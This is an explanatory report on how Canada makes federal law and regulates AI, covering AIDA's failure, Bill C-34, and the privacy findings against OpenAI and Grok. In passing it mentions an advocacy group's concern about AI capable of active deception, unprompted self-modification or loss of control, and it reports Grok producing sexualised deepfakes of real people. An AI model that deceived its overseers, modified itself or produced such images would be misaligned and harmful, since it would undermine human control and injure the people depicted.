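# AI regulation in Canada and the organisations pressing Parliament for AI safety law

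## How is a federal law made in Canada, and where do outside groups come in?

Canada has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government proposed one in June 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but the bill that contained it died in Parliament in January 2025. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is a narrower proposal that has been before Parliament since June 2026. It would place duties on social media platforms and AI chatbots. For now, AI falls under older laws on subjects such as privacy, consumer protection and crime.

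Several non-profit organisations want Parliament to go further. Some worry mostly about what chatbots do to their users now, and others about the most capable systems and where they are heading. Two terms recur in the debate about the most capable systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model from two years ago no longer counts as one. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and hold a conversation. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Witnesses in Ottawa often say "smarter-than-human AI" for roughly the same idea.

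### What Ottawa may legislate on

The Constitution Act, 1867 divides law-making between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures. It has no heading for AI, so each AI rule has to fit under an older subject. Parliament legislates on criminal law, interprovincial and international trade, telecommunications, banking, defence, patents and copyright, and it sets the rules for the federal government's own use of AI. The provinces legislate on "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts, consumer protection and employment. They also run the schools and hospitals and oversee professions such as medicine and law.

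Many uses of AI fall under both lists. Health Canada, a federal department, licenses diagnostic software as a medical device, while each province decides how its hospitals use it. Responsibility for privacy in the private sector is also divided. A federal statute covers commercial activity, but it largely does not apply within Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own privacy laws.

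The split between federal and provincial powers has already come up over Bill C-34. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's children's hospital, urged MPs to pair the bill with education about the online world and more mental health services for young people. howardalaw (2026) pointed out in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that both are provincial matters. A federal law on frontier models would need its own constitutional basis, most plausibly the trade power or the criminal law power, and a province or a company could challenge it in court.

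### From cabinet to royal assent

Parliament has three parts: the monarch, whom the Governor General represents; the Senate, with 105 appointed seats; and the House of Commons, with 343 elected members (MPs). A bill needs the agreement of all three to become law.

For a government bill, much of the work is over before Parliament sees a word. Officials in a department review the options and consult on them, and ministers then decide in cabinet which measures should become bills. The department writes a Memorandum to Cabinet asking for approval of the policy and for drafting instructions, and the Department of Justice writes the text. This is the account in HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2025), from the Library of Parliament. It is the first opening for outside groups and arguably the best one, since no minister has yet had to defend a text in public. (Paid lobbyists must register much of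 this contact.)

The parliamentary stages follow a fixed order, which the House of Commons' *Legislative Process* describes in detail:

1. First reading. After 48 hours' written notice, a minister introduces the bill. There is no debate.
2. Second reading. MPs debate the principle of the bill and cannot yet change its wording. If they vote in favour, it goes to a committee.
3. Committee. A small group of MPs hears witnesses, then goes through the text clause by clause and votes on amendments.
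4. Report stage. The whole House may debate and vote on further amendments.
5. Third reading. MPs debate the final version and vote on it.
6. Senate. Senators take the bill through a similar process. If they amend it, it returns to the House, because both chambers must pass an identical text. In practice the Senate often gives way when the House rejects its changes.
7. Royal assent. The Governor General assents, and the bill becomes an Act.

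Bill C-34 had its first reading on 10 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's official page for the bill, *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). MPs debated it over several days in October, and it then went to the House heritage committee.

Two rules limit how and when a bill can be amended. Once the House has approved a bill at second reading, the committee's amendments must stay within the bill's principle and scope. An amendment that tightens C-34's duties on chatbots can meet that test, but one that adds a licensing system for frontier models very probably cannot. A minister can avoid this limit by sending a bill to committee before second reading, when members may still alter its scope. At report stage, the Speaker will not normally select an amendment that the committee considered or could have considered. A group that misses the committee stage has therefore missed most of its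 chance to change the bill in the Commons, and its next real opening is in the Senate.

An MP outside cabinet can also introduce a bill, and outside groups can find a sympathetic MP more easily than a sympathetic minister. But a bill that spends public money needs a royal recommendation, which only the government can obtain. An MP could therefore propose new duties for AI companies, but would almost certainly need a minister's consent to set up a regulator to enforce them.

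An Act may take effect on the day it receives royal assent, on a date set in its text, or when cabinet issues an order, and different sections can take effect at different times. Many Acts leave their details to regulations, which cabinet or a regulator writes later without a vote in Parliament. Departments usually publish draft regulations in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, and invite comments, which gives outside groups another chance to influence the rules.

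A lot depends on this last step for Bill C-34. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2026) objected that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. One MP had defended this by claiming that a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. The Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules, issue orders or give guidance.

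### How a bill dies

Bills fail more often because they run out of time than because they lose a vote. Parliament works in sessions, and the Governor General can end a session on the prime minister's advice, which is called prorogation. Any government bill that has not received royal assent by then lapses, whatever stage it has reached, because it belongs to the session in which it was introduced. In the next session, the House can agree to revive the bill at the stage where it stopped.

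Dissolution ends the whole Parliament so that an election can take place. It also cancels every pending bill, including bills from individual MPs, which survive prorogation in the House. A new government that wants the same law must start again at first reading. Prorogation ended Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, and an election followed before anyone could revive it.

Committee inquiries lapse in the same way, but a committee in a later session can take up the subject again and use the earlier evidence.

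### Reviewing a bill and studying a subject

House committees review bills and conduct studies. When a committee reviews a bill, it can amend the bill's text. In a study, it hears evidence on a subject and writes a report with recommendations, but it cannot amend legislation. If the committee asks for a response, the government must table a comprehensive one within 120 days, but it can disagree with the recommendations.

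Studies are still worth a group's time because they put evidence on the public record and may take place years before there is a bill to amend. But they are also easier to push aside. The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) voted in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. By April 2026 its chair, the Conservative MP John Brassard, was blaming competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for the lack of attention to the subject, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026).

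ETHI can choose topics within its mandate, and the House may also send it bills, according to the committee's House of Commons page. Two other Commons committees matter for AI law. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) had Bill C-27 before it when the bill died, and the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage has Bill C-34. In the Senate, AI comes up mainly in three committees: Social Affairs, Science and Technology; Human Rights; and Transport and Communications.

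### At the witness table

Committees choose their witnesses, and nobody has a right to testify. Members give the clerk, the committee's administrative officer, lists of people they would like to hear, and the committee chooses among them based on the type of study and the time available. For an outside group, the practical step is to persuade a member to put its name on a list. The committee usually pays witnesses' travel costs, and it can summon a witness who declines to appear. According to House of Commons guidance, witnesses have the same immunity from lawsuits as MPs for what they say to the committee, but not if they repeat it elsewhere.

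ETHI's meeting of 26 January 2026 shows the usual format. The only witness in the first hour was Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, because bad roads had delayed a second. The chair gave him up to five minutes for an opening statement. The House of Commons' transcript, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026), shows that a Conservative, a Liberal and a member of the Bloc Québécois then had six minutes each for questions, followed by a second round of five-minute turns. An MP's time includes the witness's answers, and MPs often spend a good part of it giving their own views. A witness with a complicated proposal therefore has up to five uninterrupted minutes to explain it and must fit the rest into answers to members' questions.

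Any person or organisation may submit a written brief to a parliamentary committee, whether or not the committee invites them to speak. OpenCouncil's *Submit a brief to a parliamentary committee with your recommendations* gives a general limit of ten pages and advises making recommendations as specific as possible, especially those on amendments to a bill. Committee members receive a brief only once it is in both English and French, so the House of Commons asks witnesses to send theirs at least five working days before they appear.

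The hearings on Bill C-34 included examples of both methods. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of testimony, starting in the week of 16 November 2026. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, testified on 17 November, asked for three sets of changes, and then urged its supporters to write to their MPs. According to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC* (CHPC is the heritage committee's abbreviation), the group's community has sent the government nearly 28,000 messages about online harms since 2021. In *Fixing Bill C-34*, Geist (2026) published a brief that offered the committee replacement wording for parts of the bill. A member can propose such wording almost unchanged, whereas a general plea for stronger protection must first be drafted into an amendment. Witness hearings ended on 8 December, and the committee is due to consider amendments in the new year.

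### Who has the votes

Whether those amendments pass depends on how many seats each party holds, which has changed since the last election. In April 2025 the Liberals under Mark Carney won 169 seats, three short of a majority. Over the following year, four Conservative MPs and one New Democrat joined them. Three by-election wins on 13 April 2026 then brought the Liberals to 174. No federal government had ever gone from a minority to a majority between elections, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME. Six more by-elections on 7 December raised the total to 176, according to *Mark Carney strengthens majority as Trump trade war continues* (Percival, 2026).

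| Party | Seats at the April 2025 election | Seats after the by-elections of 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 169 | 176 |
| Conservative | 144 | 137 |
| Bloc Québécois | 22 | 21 |
| New Democratic | 7 | 7 |
| Green | 1 | 1 |
| Vacant | 0 | 1 |

The change reached the committees within weeks. During the minority, most had four Liberals, four Conservatives and one Bloc member, so the opposition could outvote the government. This let it rewrite bills, force inquiries and slow legislation down, according to the radio station CKOM. The government's House leader, Steven MacKinnon, proposed seven Liberals, four Conservatives and one Bloc member for most committees, arguing that a party with a majority in the House traditionally has one in committee. The Liberals voted to limit debate on the restructuring motion and passed it late on 27 April 2026, and the opposition accused them of a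 power grab, according to Narcity's *Liberals pass motion to restructure committees* (2026).

In 2025, an outside group could hope to win an amendment by persuading the Conservatives and the Bloc. It now needs the support of Liberal members and, in practice, the minister. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for Bill C-34, repeatedly told the heritage committee that he was open to amendments; howardalaw replied that ministers always say so and rarely mean it. Opposition members can still suggest witnesses, ask awkward questions and put amendments to a vote, even if they expect to lose.

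The Liberals have a majority in the House of Commons but no caucus in the Senate, so the government cannot count on party discipline to get a bill through the Senate unchanged. In October 2026, the largest Senate bloc was the Independent Senators Group, with 37 of the 93 sitting senators, and the Conservatives had 13.

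## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and why did it fail?

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Its first two parts would have replaced the federal privacy law for business and created a tribunal to impose fines and hear appeals. They reused much of an earlier bill that had died in 2021. Part 3, which contained AIDA, was new and relied on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade.

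### The text of June 2022

AIDA covered businesses that designed, developed, supplied or managed the operation of AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spying agency. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, explains the Act section by section.

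Most of the duties applied only to a high-impact system, which the bill defined as one that met criteria in regulations. Cabinet would write those regulations after the bill passed. A business had to assess whether its system met the criteria and record its reasons. If the system was high-impact, the business had to:

- identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output;
- monitor compliance with its mitigation measures and check that they worked;
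- keep records describing those measures in general terms;
- publish a plain-language description of the system, including its uses, its output and the mitigation measures;
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or economic loss. "Biased output" meant output that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability. The bill left the definition of "material harm" to regulations and never defined "serious harm".

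The minister would have enforced the Act. With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the minister could order an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to fix what the audit found. The minister could also order a company to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could, but did not have to, designate a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate to them any power except making regulations.

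Part 2 of the Act would have created criminal offences that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. It would have been a crime to build or run a system with personal information that the person knew or believed came from an offence. It would also have been a crime to release a system that caused serious injury or substantial property damage, if the person knew this was likely or was reckless about the risk. A third offence would have covered releasing a system to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss.

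| Offence | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | The greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue; on summary conviction, $5 million and 2% | A fine at the court's discretion; on summary conviction, $50,000 |
| The criminal offences in Part 2 | The greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue; on summary conviction, $20 million and 4% | A fine at the court's discretion, five years less a day in prison, or both; on summary conviction, $100,000, two years less a day, or both |

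Summary conviction is the simpler procedure that prosecutors use for less serious cases. A company that had breached its duties could avoid conviction by showing due diligence. Cabinet could also set up a system of administrative penalties, but the bill did not set the amounts.

### The amendments of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced the bill, which had no rules specific to general-purpose AI. On 28 November 2023 he sent INDU a long set of amendments to AIDA. In an accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the federal industry department, wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

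The main answer to that request was a list. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within one of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay and promotion;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind;
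4. the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals;
7. police work.

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, after considering how severe the effects on individuals and society could be and whether another law already dealt with them.

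AIDA would have set separate duties for suppliers and operators of general-purpose systems. Before launching one, the supplier would have to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation, and include features for human oversight. It would also have to make "best efforts" to let the public recognise text, images, audio and video as AI-generated, and have a qualified third party assess its compliance. The operator would have to keep monitoring the system. If it caused serious harm, or the safeguards against serious harm failed, the operator would have to shut it down until better safeguards were in place and report to the commissioner. These duties were the closest AIDA came to rules for frontier models, though they applied according to how many purposes a system served, not how capable it was.

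The amendments narrowed the Act in one respect. The original text regulated design and development, while the amended text applied only once someone put a system on the market or into use. The department wanted to match the European Union's AI Act and spare companies from having to show compliance during research.

The commissioner would gain legal powers to audit companies, enter business premises, test systems and publish an annual report. The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner would have to refuse in writing if there were no reasonable grounds. Yet the commissioner would remain an official of the industry department, and the minister would still issue orders to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister appointed no commissioner, the commissioner's powers would pass to the minister.

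### A hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a Toronto company sells software that ranks job applications using another firm's model, and a retail chain with shops in several provinces buys it. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), compiled for a law firm, merges both versions of the bill's text, so readers can trace how each would apply to the software.

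| | Text of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool high-impact? | Unknown until cabinet wrote the criteria | Yes, because recruitment is in class 1 |
| The firm that made the model | Unclear, since the text did not treat models separately from systems | Must take measures on training data and biased output, and supply a model card describing the model |
| The company selling the tool | Must assess and mitigate risks, monitor the results, keep records and publish a description | Must also test its mitigation, include features for human oversight, check reliability and write a manual, all before the first sale |
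| The retailer using it | Much the same duties as the seller | Must oversee the tool, accept feedback from users, publish a description and respond to serious harm |
| If the tool ranks women lower | Mitigation, plus notice to the minister if this counted as "material harm" | Mitigation, plus a report to the commissioner if this counted as "serious harm" |

The amended text would have made the obligations of all three businesses much clearer. Its benefit to a rejected applicant is less certain. The department's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, so a tool that unfairly gave women lower scores might never have triggered a report, although a large enough economic loss could arguably have counted. The amendments would have let the minister withdraw a tool that its owner could not bring into compliance, even without a risk of imminent harm.

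Neither version gave the applicant a way to complain to the regulator. Part 1 of the bill, the privacy law, included a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it covered job applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks and telecommunications companies, so the retailer's applicants would probably not have had that right.

### Objections and replies

Many complaints were about how the government had prepared the bill. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) said the government had held no meaningful consultation outside the AI industry before introducing AIDA. It also cited the Assembly of First Nations' objection that there had been no nation-to-nation consultation. The package's backers included OpenMedia, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights.

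On 9 October 2024, the Conservative MP Bernard Généreux told the House that the government had consulted 300 groups, but only after introducing the bill (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #352 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). The Liberal MP Kevin Lamoureux replied that committees exist to gather such input and that nobody should criticise the government for amending a bill in response. His reply is a reasonable defence of the amendments, but it does not answer the First Nations' objection, because a committee hearing is not a discussion between governments.

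Elizabeth May, the Green leader, found the definition of a high-impact system circular. Openparliament.ca quotes her as saying, "we do not have regulations yet. When will we know what the bill means?" The government's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* described the framework as a first step towards a new regulatory system. The list of seven classes partly answered May's objection, but many of the duties still depended on future regulations.

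The list also created new disputes. Michael Geist told INDU that he found it puzzling to put search and social media algorithms in the same category as police or health uses, and that he knew of no other country that had done so (openparliament.ca). The Conservative MP Rick Perkins, citing the lawyer Barry Sookman, argued that this class would give the government legal authority over online content, with few safeguards (openparliament.ca). The department included these algorithms on the grounds that they influence what people see and can say online, and that biased moderation can silence minorities.

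Groups that agreed on little else objected to where the regulator would sit. In a *Joint letter of concern*, civil society organisations told Champagne that it was inappropriate for AI regulation to fall entirely under a department whose job includes supporting the industry. In its amendments, the government acknowledged the possible conflict of interest and promised to separate the commissioner from the department's other work. But it kept the commissioner inside the department, so the critics had good reason to remain dissatisfied.

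Balsillie and his co-signatories also objected that AIDA defined harm only as harm to individuals. A system might slightly lower the quality of service across a neighbourhood without causing any resident a loss that would count as harm under the Act. The amendments required cabinet to consider effects on society when it changed the list of classes but did not change the definition of harm. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association also pressed for stronger protection of rights, including equality, in submissions with 23 recommendations, according to Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*.

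Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada responded to questions about government uses of AI by saying that public bodies already had to respect the Charter of Rights and that federal institutions had to follow an internal directive on automated decisions. It added that AIDA would also apply to companies that sold high-impact systems to police, courts and hospitals. But AIDA exempted products under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies, which the Assembly of First Nations called "chilling".

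Businesses complained about breadth and cost. Cohere, a Toronto AI company, told INDU that far more uses of AI would face legal requirements in Canada than in the EU, and asked for a definition limited to significant risks. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) was also concerned about the definition, including the broad class covering services. The Canadian Bankers Association called the changes a significant step forward but wanted public consultation on the regulations. The department replied that obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation, and that the commissioner would have to consider a company's size. Businesses could not easily check this until they saw the regulations.

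### Repair it or withdraw it

On 1 March 2024 INDU received opposite advice from two sets of advocates who shared many of these criticisms.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's group, AI Governance and Safety Canada, asked the committee not to give up. Companies were racing to build smarter-than-human AI, it argued, and Canadians could not afford to wait for another bill. AI Governance and Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) called the adjustable list of classes "a very elegant solution" and found the general-purpose duties proportionate. It then asked for five more changes:

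- define high-impact systems by dangerous capabilities, such as active deception or unprompted self-modification, as well as by use;
- remove the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open-source AI;
- let the commissioner make regulations, under the oversight of Parliament;
- put the types of company that the Act regulates in a schedule, so that cabinet could later add others, such as hardware suppliers;
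- name the individual in each company who is legally liable.

The group also opposed the new rule restricting the Act to systems on the market or in use, because some of the worst risks, including loss of control, can arise while a company is still developing a system. It supplied full replacement wording for the Act.

Balsillie and colleagues wanted the government to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, consult the public and redraft it. They compared the Act to an aircraft "thoroughly unfit to fly". In case the committee went ahead anyway, they attached amendments. These would have made the commissioner an independent officer of Parliament with power to receive complaints, and required human rights assessments for all AI systems and a parliamentary committee review of the Act every three years.

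In their submissions, both groups asked for independent oversight and an end to the security exemption, and both objected to defining high-impact systems by intended use alone. They disagreed mostly about the alternative to passing the bill. Balsillie and his co-signatories thought a flawed law would entrench commercial interests and saw no advantage in legislating first. Tessari L'Allié's group thought that a government that withdrew the bill might not produce a better one soon. No replacement has appeared so far, which supports that forecast but does not show that AIDA would have worked well. In 2026 Tessari L'Allié told MPs that his group still broadly supported what had been in Bill C-27, according to openparliament.ca.

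### From first reading to prorogation

The bill moved slowly, and the House did not approve it at second reading until 24 April 2023, ten months after its introduction. Members voted separately on Part 3, which the Speaker declared carried, according to openparliament.ca. The vote was 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's official page for the bill, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). In June the Conservatives moved to divide the bill into three so that MPs could study and vote on each part separately. The Liberals opposed the motion and called it a delaying tactic, according to openparliament.ca.

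INDU held its first meeting on the bill on 26 September 2023. Champagne described the amendments he would accept but did not bring their wording. Perkins was annoyed enough to propose adjourning a later hearing before departmental experts could testify, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. The committee agreed to wait for the text of the AIDA amendments until its hearings turned to AI, and the text arrived after ten meetings on the bill.

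In April 2024 members began reviewing the bill clause by clause. Clause 2, which contained the new privacy act, came long before clause 39, which contained AIDA. While members were still on the first amendment, the chair, Joël Lightbound, warned that 155 more remained on clause 2 alone. The Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull complained that Perkins's questions about the AI part looked "very much like a filibuster", as recorded on openparliament.ca.

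The committee made some progress on privacy and then got stuck on the proposed tribunal. The Conservatives considered it an extra layer of bureaucracy and wanted to give its powers to the Privacy Commissioner, while the government wanted to keep the tribunal. Turnbull later conceded that the members had "reached an impasse", but he denied that his own long exchanges with officials had been a filibuster, according to openparliament.ca.

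The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology held its last meeting on the bill on 26 September 2024. Lightbound opened it by telling the departmental officials that he had little hope anyone would question them. The transcript, *Evidence, Number 136* (2024), shows that members spent most of the morning on Conservative motions about a clean-technology fund and subsidies for electric vehicles. Brian Masse of the New Democrats suggested pausing until the government returned with a new position on the tribunal. Members planned to study credit cards next and then resume work on Bill C-27.

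They never resumed. Two weeks later, Généreux told the House that his side had sent Champagne its answer on how to settle the bill and was still waiting for a reply. Meanwhile, a dispute over documents about the clean-technology fund was taking up much of the House's time. On 6 January 2025, with INDU still on clause 2 after 34 meetings, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request.

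### Why it failed

The opposition mainly blames bad drafting for AIDA's failure, and this explanation is partly right. By Généreux's count, members faced about 250 amendments, 55 of them from the government itself. A bill that needs so many changes uses up hearings and gives opponents an argument for taking their time. But INDU never reached a vote on AIDA's wording, so faults in that wording cannot have directly caused it to fail.

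The direct cause of AIDA's failure was the dispute over the privacy tribunal, which affected AIDA only because the government had put both in one bill and refused to divide it. Bundling therefore probably deserves the most blame. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait behind clause 2, but it might still have failed, because the Conservatives had their own objections to it and many in civil society wanted a separate bill so that the government could start again.

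The government and the opposition both contributed to the delay. Opposition members filled meetings with unrelated motions and long questions. But about half of the time between first reading and prorogation had passed before INDU held its first meeting on the bill. A government has the most control over that part of the timetable, and Généreux pointed out that two other government bills had gone ahead of C-27.

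The lost time was harder to recover because the Liberals had a minority and needed the support of at least one opposition party on the committee. At that last meeting, the opposition outvoted them six to five to demand documents about the clean-technology fund. A more secure government could have forced a decision on the tribunal or given it up earlier.

The Liberals could have reintroduced the Act after prorogation and the election, which they won, but they chose not to. Privacy reform has returned in Bill C-36, which is at second reading according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, but the bill's title does not mention an AI act.

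## Which rules apply to AI in Canada now?

Because AIDA never passed, a company that builds or uses AI in Canada is mostly subject to laws that do not mention AI. A few newer rules do mention AI or automated decisions, but each covers one group of users, such as federal departments or Ontario employers.

| Rule | Who it binds | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal private-sector privacy law | Businesses, in their commercial activities | Privacy Commissioner and Federal Court | In force |
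| Quebec's private-sector privacy law, as amended by Law 25 | Businesses in Quebec | Quebec's privacy regulator | In force; rules on automated decisions since September 2023 |
| Human rights statutes | Employers, landlords and service providers | Federal and provincial commissions and tribunals | In force |
| Consumer protection statutes | Businesses that sell to consumers | Provincial authorities and courts | In force |
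| Competition Act | Businesses | Competition Bureau, Competition Tribunal and courts | In force |
| Criminal Code | Everyone | Police and prosecutors | In force |
| Guideline E-23 on model risk | Banks, insurers and other federally regulated lenders | The federal bank regulator | New version takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | About 97 federal institutions | Treasury Board | In force |
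| Ontario's job-posting rule | Employers with 25 or more employees | Ontario's labour ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| Ontario's public-sector AI statute | Provincial and local public bodies | Ontario government | Passed in 2024; the AI duties depend on regulations |

### Privacy law and the chatbot investigations

The federal privacy law for business is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), passed in 2000. A business generally needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal information. Even with consent, it may do so only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. People can also ask what a business holds about them and have errors corrected. AI models learn from personal information and can produce it, so the Privacy Commissioner has applied the Act to two of the best-known chatbots.

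In May 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on how OpenAI had trained the early versions of ChatGPT. The commissioner's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists several breaches. OpenAI had gathered vast amounts of personal information without valid consent, which could include health conditions, political views and details about children. It had not adequately warned users that answers could be false, or given everyone an easy way to have information corrected or deleted.

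The four regulators then reached different outcomes. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI had started to mask names and phone numbers in its training data and had promised further changes. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because their consent rules differ from the federal ones, and models built on data scraped from the internet break them. Quebec resolved some issues but not consent. A chatbot can therefore satisfy the federal commissioner and still break the law in Vancouver or Calgary. The investigation took three years, and by the end OpenAI had already retired the models in question.

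The second case moved faster. In January 2026 the commissioner opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI after news reports that their chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people, including children. The companies argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even if the scene never happened. The commissioner also found that PIPEDA applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if they have no office there. Most large AI companies would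 meet that test. A court could disagree with the commissioner's readings of the Act.

X Corp. and xAI rejected the findings but agreed to send quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fixed the problem. The commissioner could not have compelled them to do so. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that current law gives the commissioner no power to issue orders, and that Commissioner Philippe Dufresne wants that power and the power to impose financial penalties. For now, he can take a company to the Federal Court, which hears the case afresh and can issue orders and award damages. Bill C-36, the pending privacy bill, is the government's latest attempt at reform.

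### Human rights, consumer, competition and criminal law

Human rights law is probably the strongest existing protection against biased systems. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, and provincial codes cover nearly everyone else. Discrimination does not have to be intentional, so an employer whose software rejects women at a higher rate than men may have discriminated, even if another company wrote the software. But the rejected applicant must first show a connection between the rejection and a protected characteristic such as sex or disability. That is hard to do without seeing the software's scores, and harder still without knowing that the employer used it.

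Provincial consumer protection statutes forbid businesses to mislead their customers, and negligence law also applies when a chatbot gives wrong information. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about $812 because the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but a company would struggle to make the same argument elsewhere.

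The federal Competition Act also prohibits misleading advertising, and a business must adequately test any claim about a product's performance before advertising it. A company therefore needs evidence to say its hiring software is free of bias, but the Act doesn't require testing if the company makes no such claim. Penalties can reach $10 million or three times the benefit from the conduct, whichever is greater, or 3% of global revenue if the benefit can't reasonably be calculated. Since June 2025, private parties, including advocacy groups, have been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring such cases themselves. The Act's ban on price-fixing is less useful against AI because it covers only agreements between competitors, and two landlords whose pricing software independently learns to keep rents high may not have made one.

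The Criminal Code applies to people who use AI to commit fraud, impersonate someone or make threats. Its definition of child sexual abuse material includes computer-made images. The offence of sharing intimate images without consent was a poorer fit for AI because Parliament wrote it with real recordings in mind. In December 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend it to sexual deepfakes. Criminal law is least suited to accidents, because a prosecutor must usually prove that a person intended the harm or was at least reckless or grossly negligent. A developer who did not foresee what a model would do may not meet any of these standards.

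### The bank regulator's guideline

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) explains how they should manage the risks of models, a term that covers older statistical methods as well as AI. An institution should:

- find every model it uses, including those it buys from other companies;
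- keep an inventory of all models whose risk is more than negligible;
- give each model a risk rating, based on factors such as its complexity, its autonomy and its effects on customers;
- review, approve and monitor models, with more scrutiny for riskier ones.

For AI, the institution should also consider how explainable a model needs to be, whether it could produce biased outcomes, and what other controls a "black box" model requires. The guideline sets expectations and does not have the force of a statute. Still, banks rarely ignore OSFI, because it supervises them continuously and can make them hold more capital.

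The new guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, a 2017 version applies only to deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*), so neither version covers insurers yet. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of an adverse financial impact, including through damage to reputation, so a model that treated some customers unfairly would concern OSFI mainly because it might lose the bank money.

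### The federal government's rules for its own decisions

The federal government's most detailed AI rules are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds its own departments. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments bought or developed after April 2020, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

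The directive covers departments' systems that make, or help an official make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and tools that summarise a client's file for the officer deciding on a benefit, but not spam filters or chatbots that only direct people to government websites. The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, although the guide encourages departments that use national security systems to follow as much of it as they can.

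If the directive applies, the department goes through these steps:

1. At the start of the design phase, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.
2. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels.
3. The department carries out the requirements for that level. At every level, it must also consult its lawyers, test the system for bias, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.
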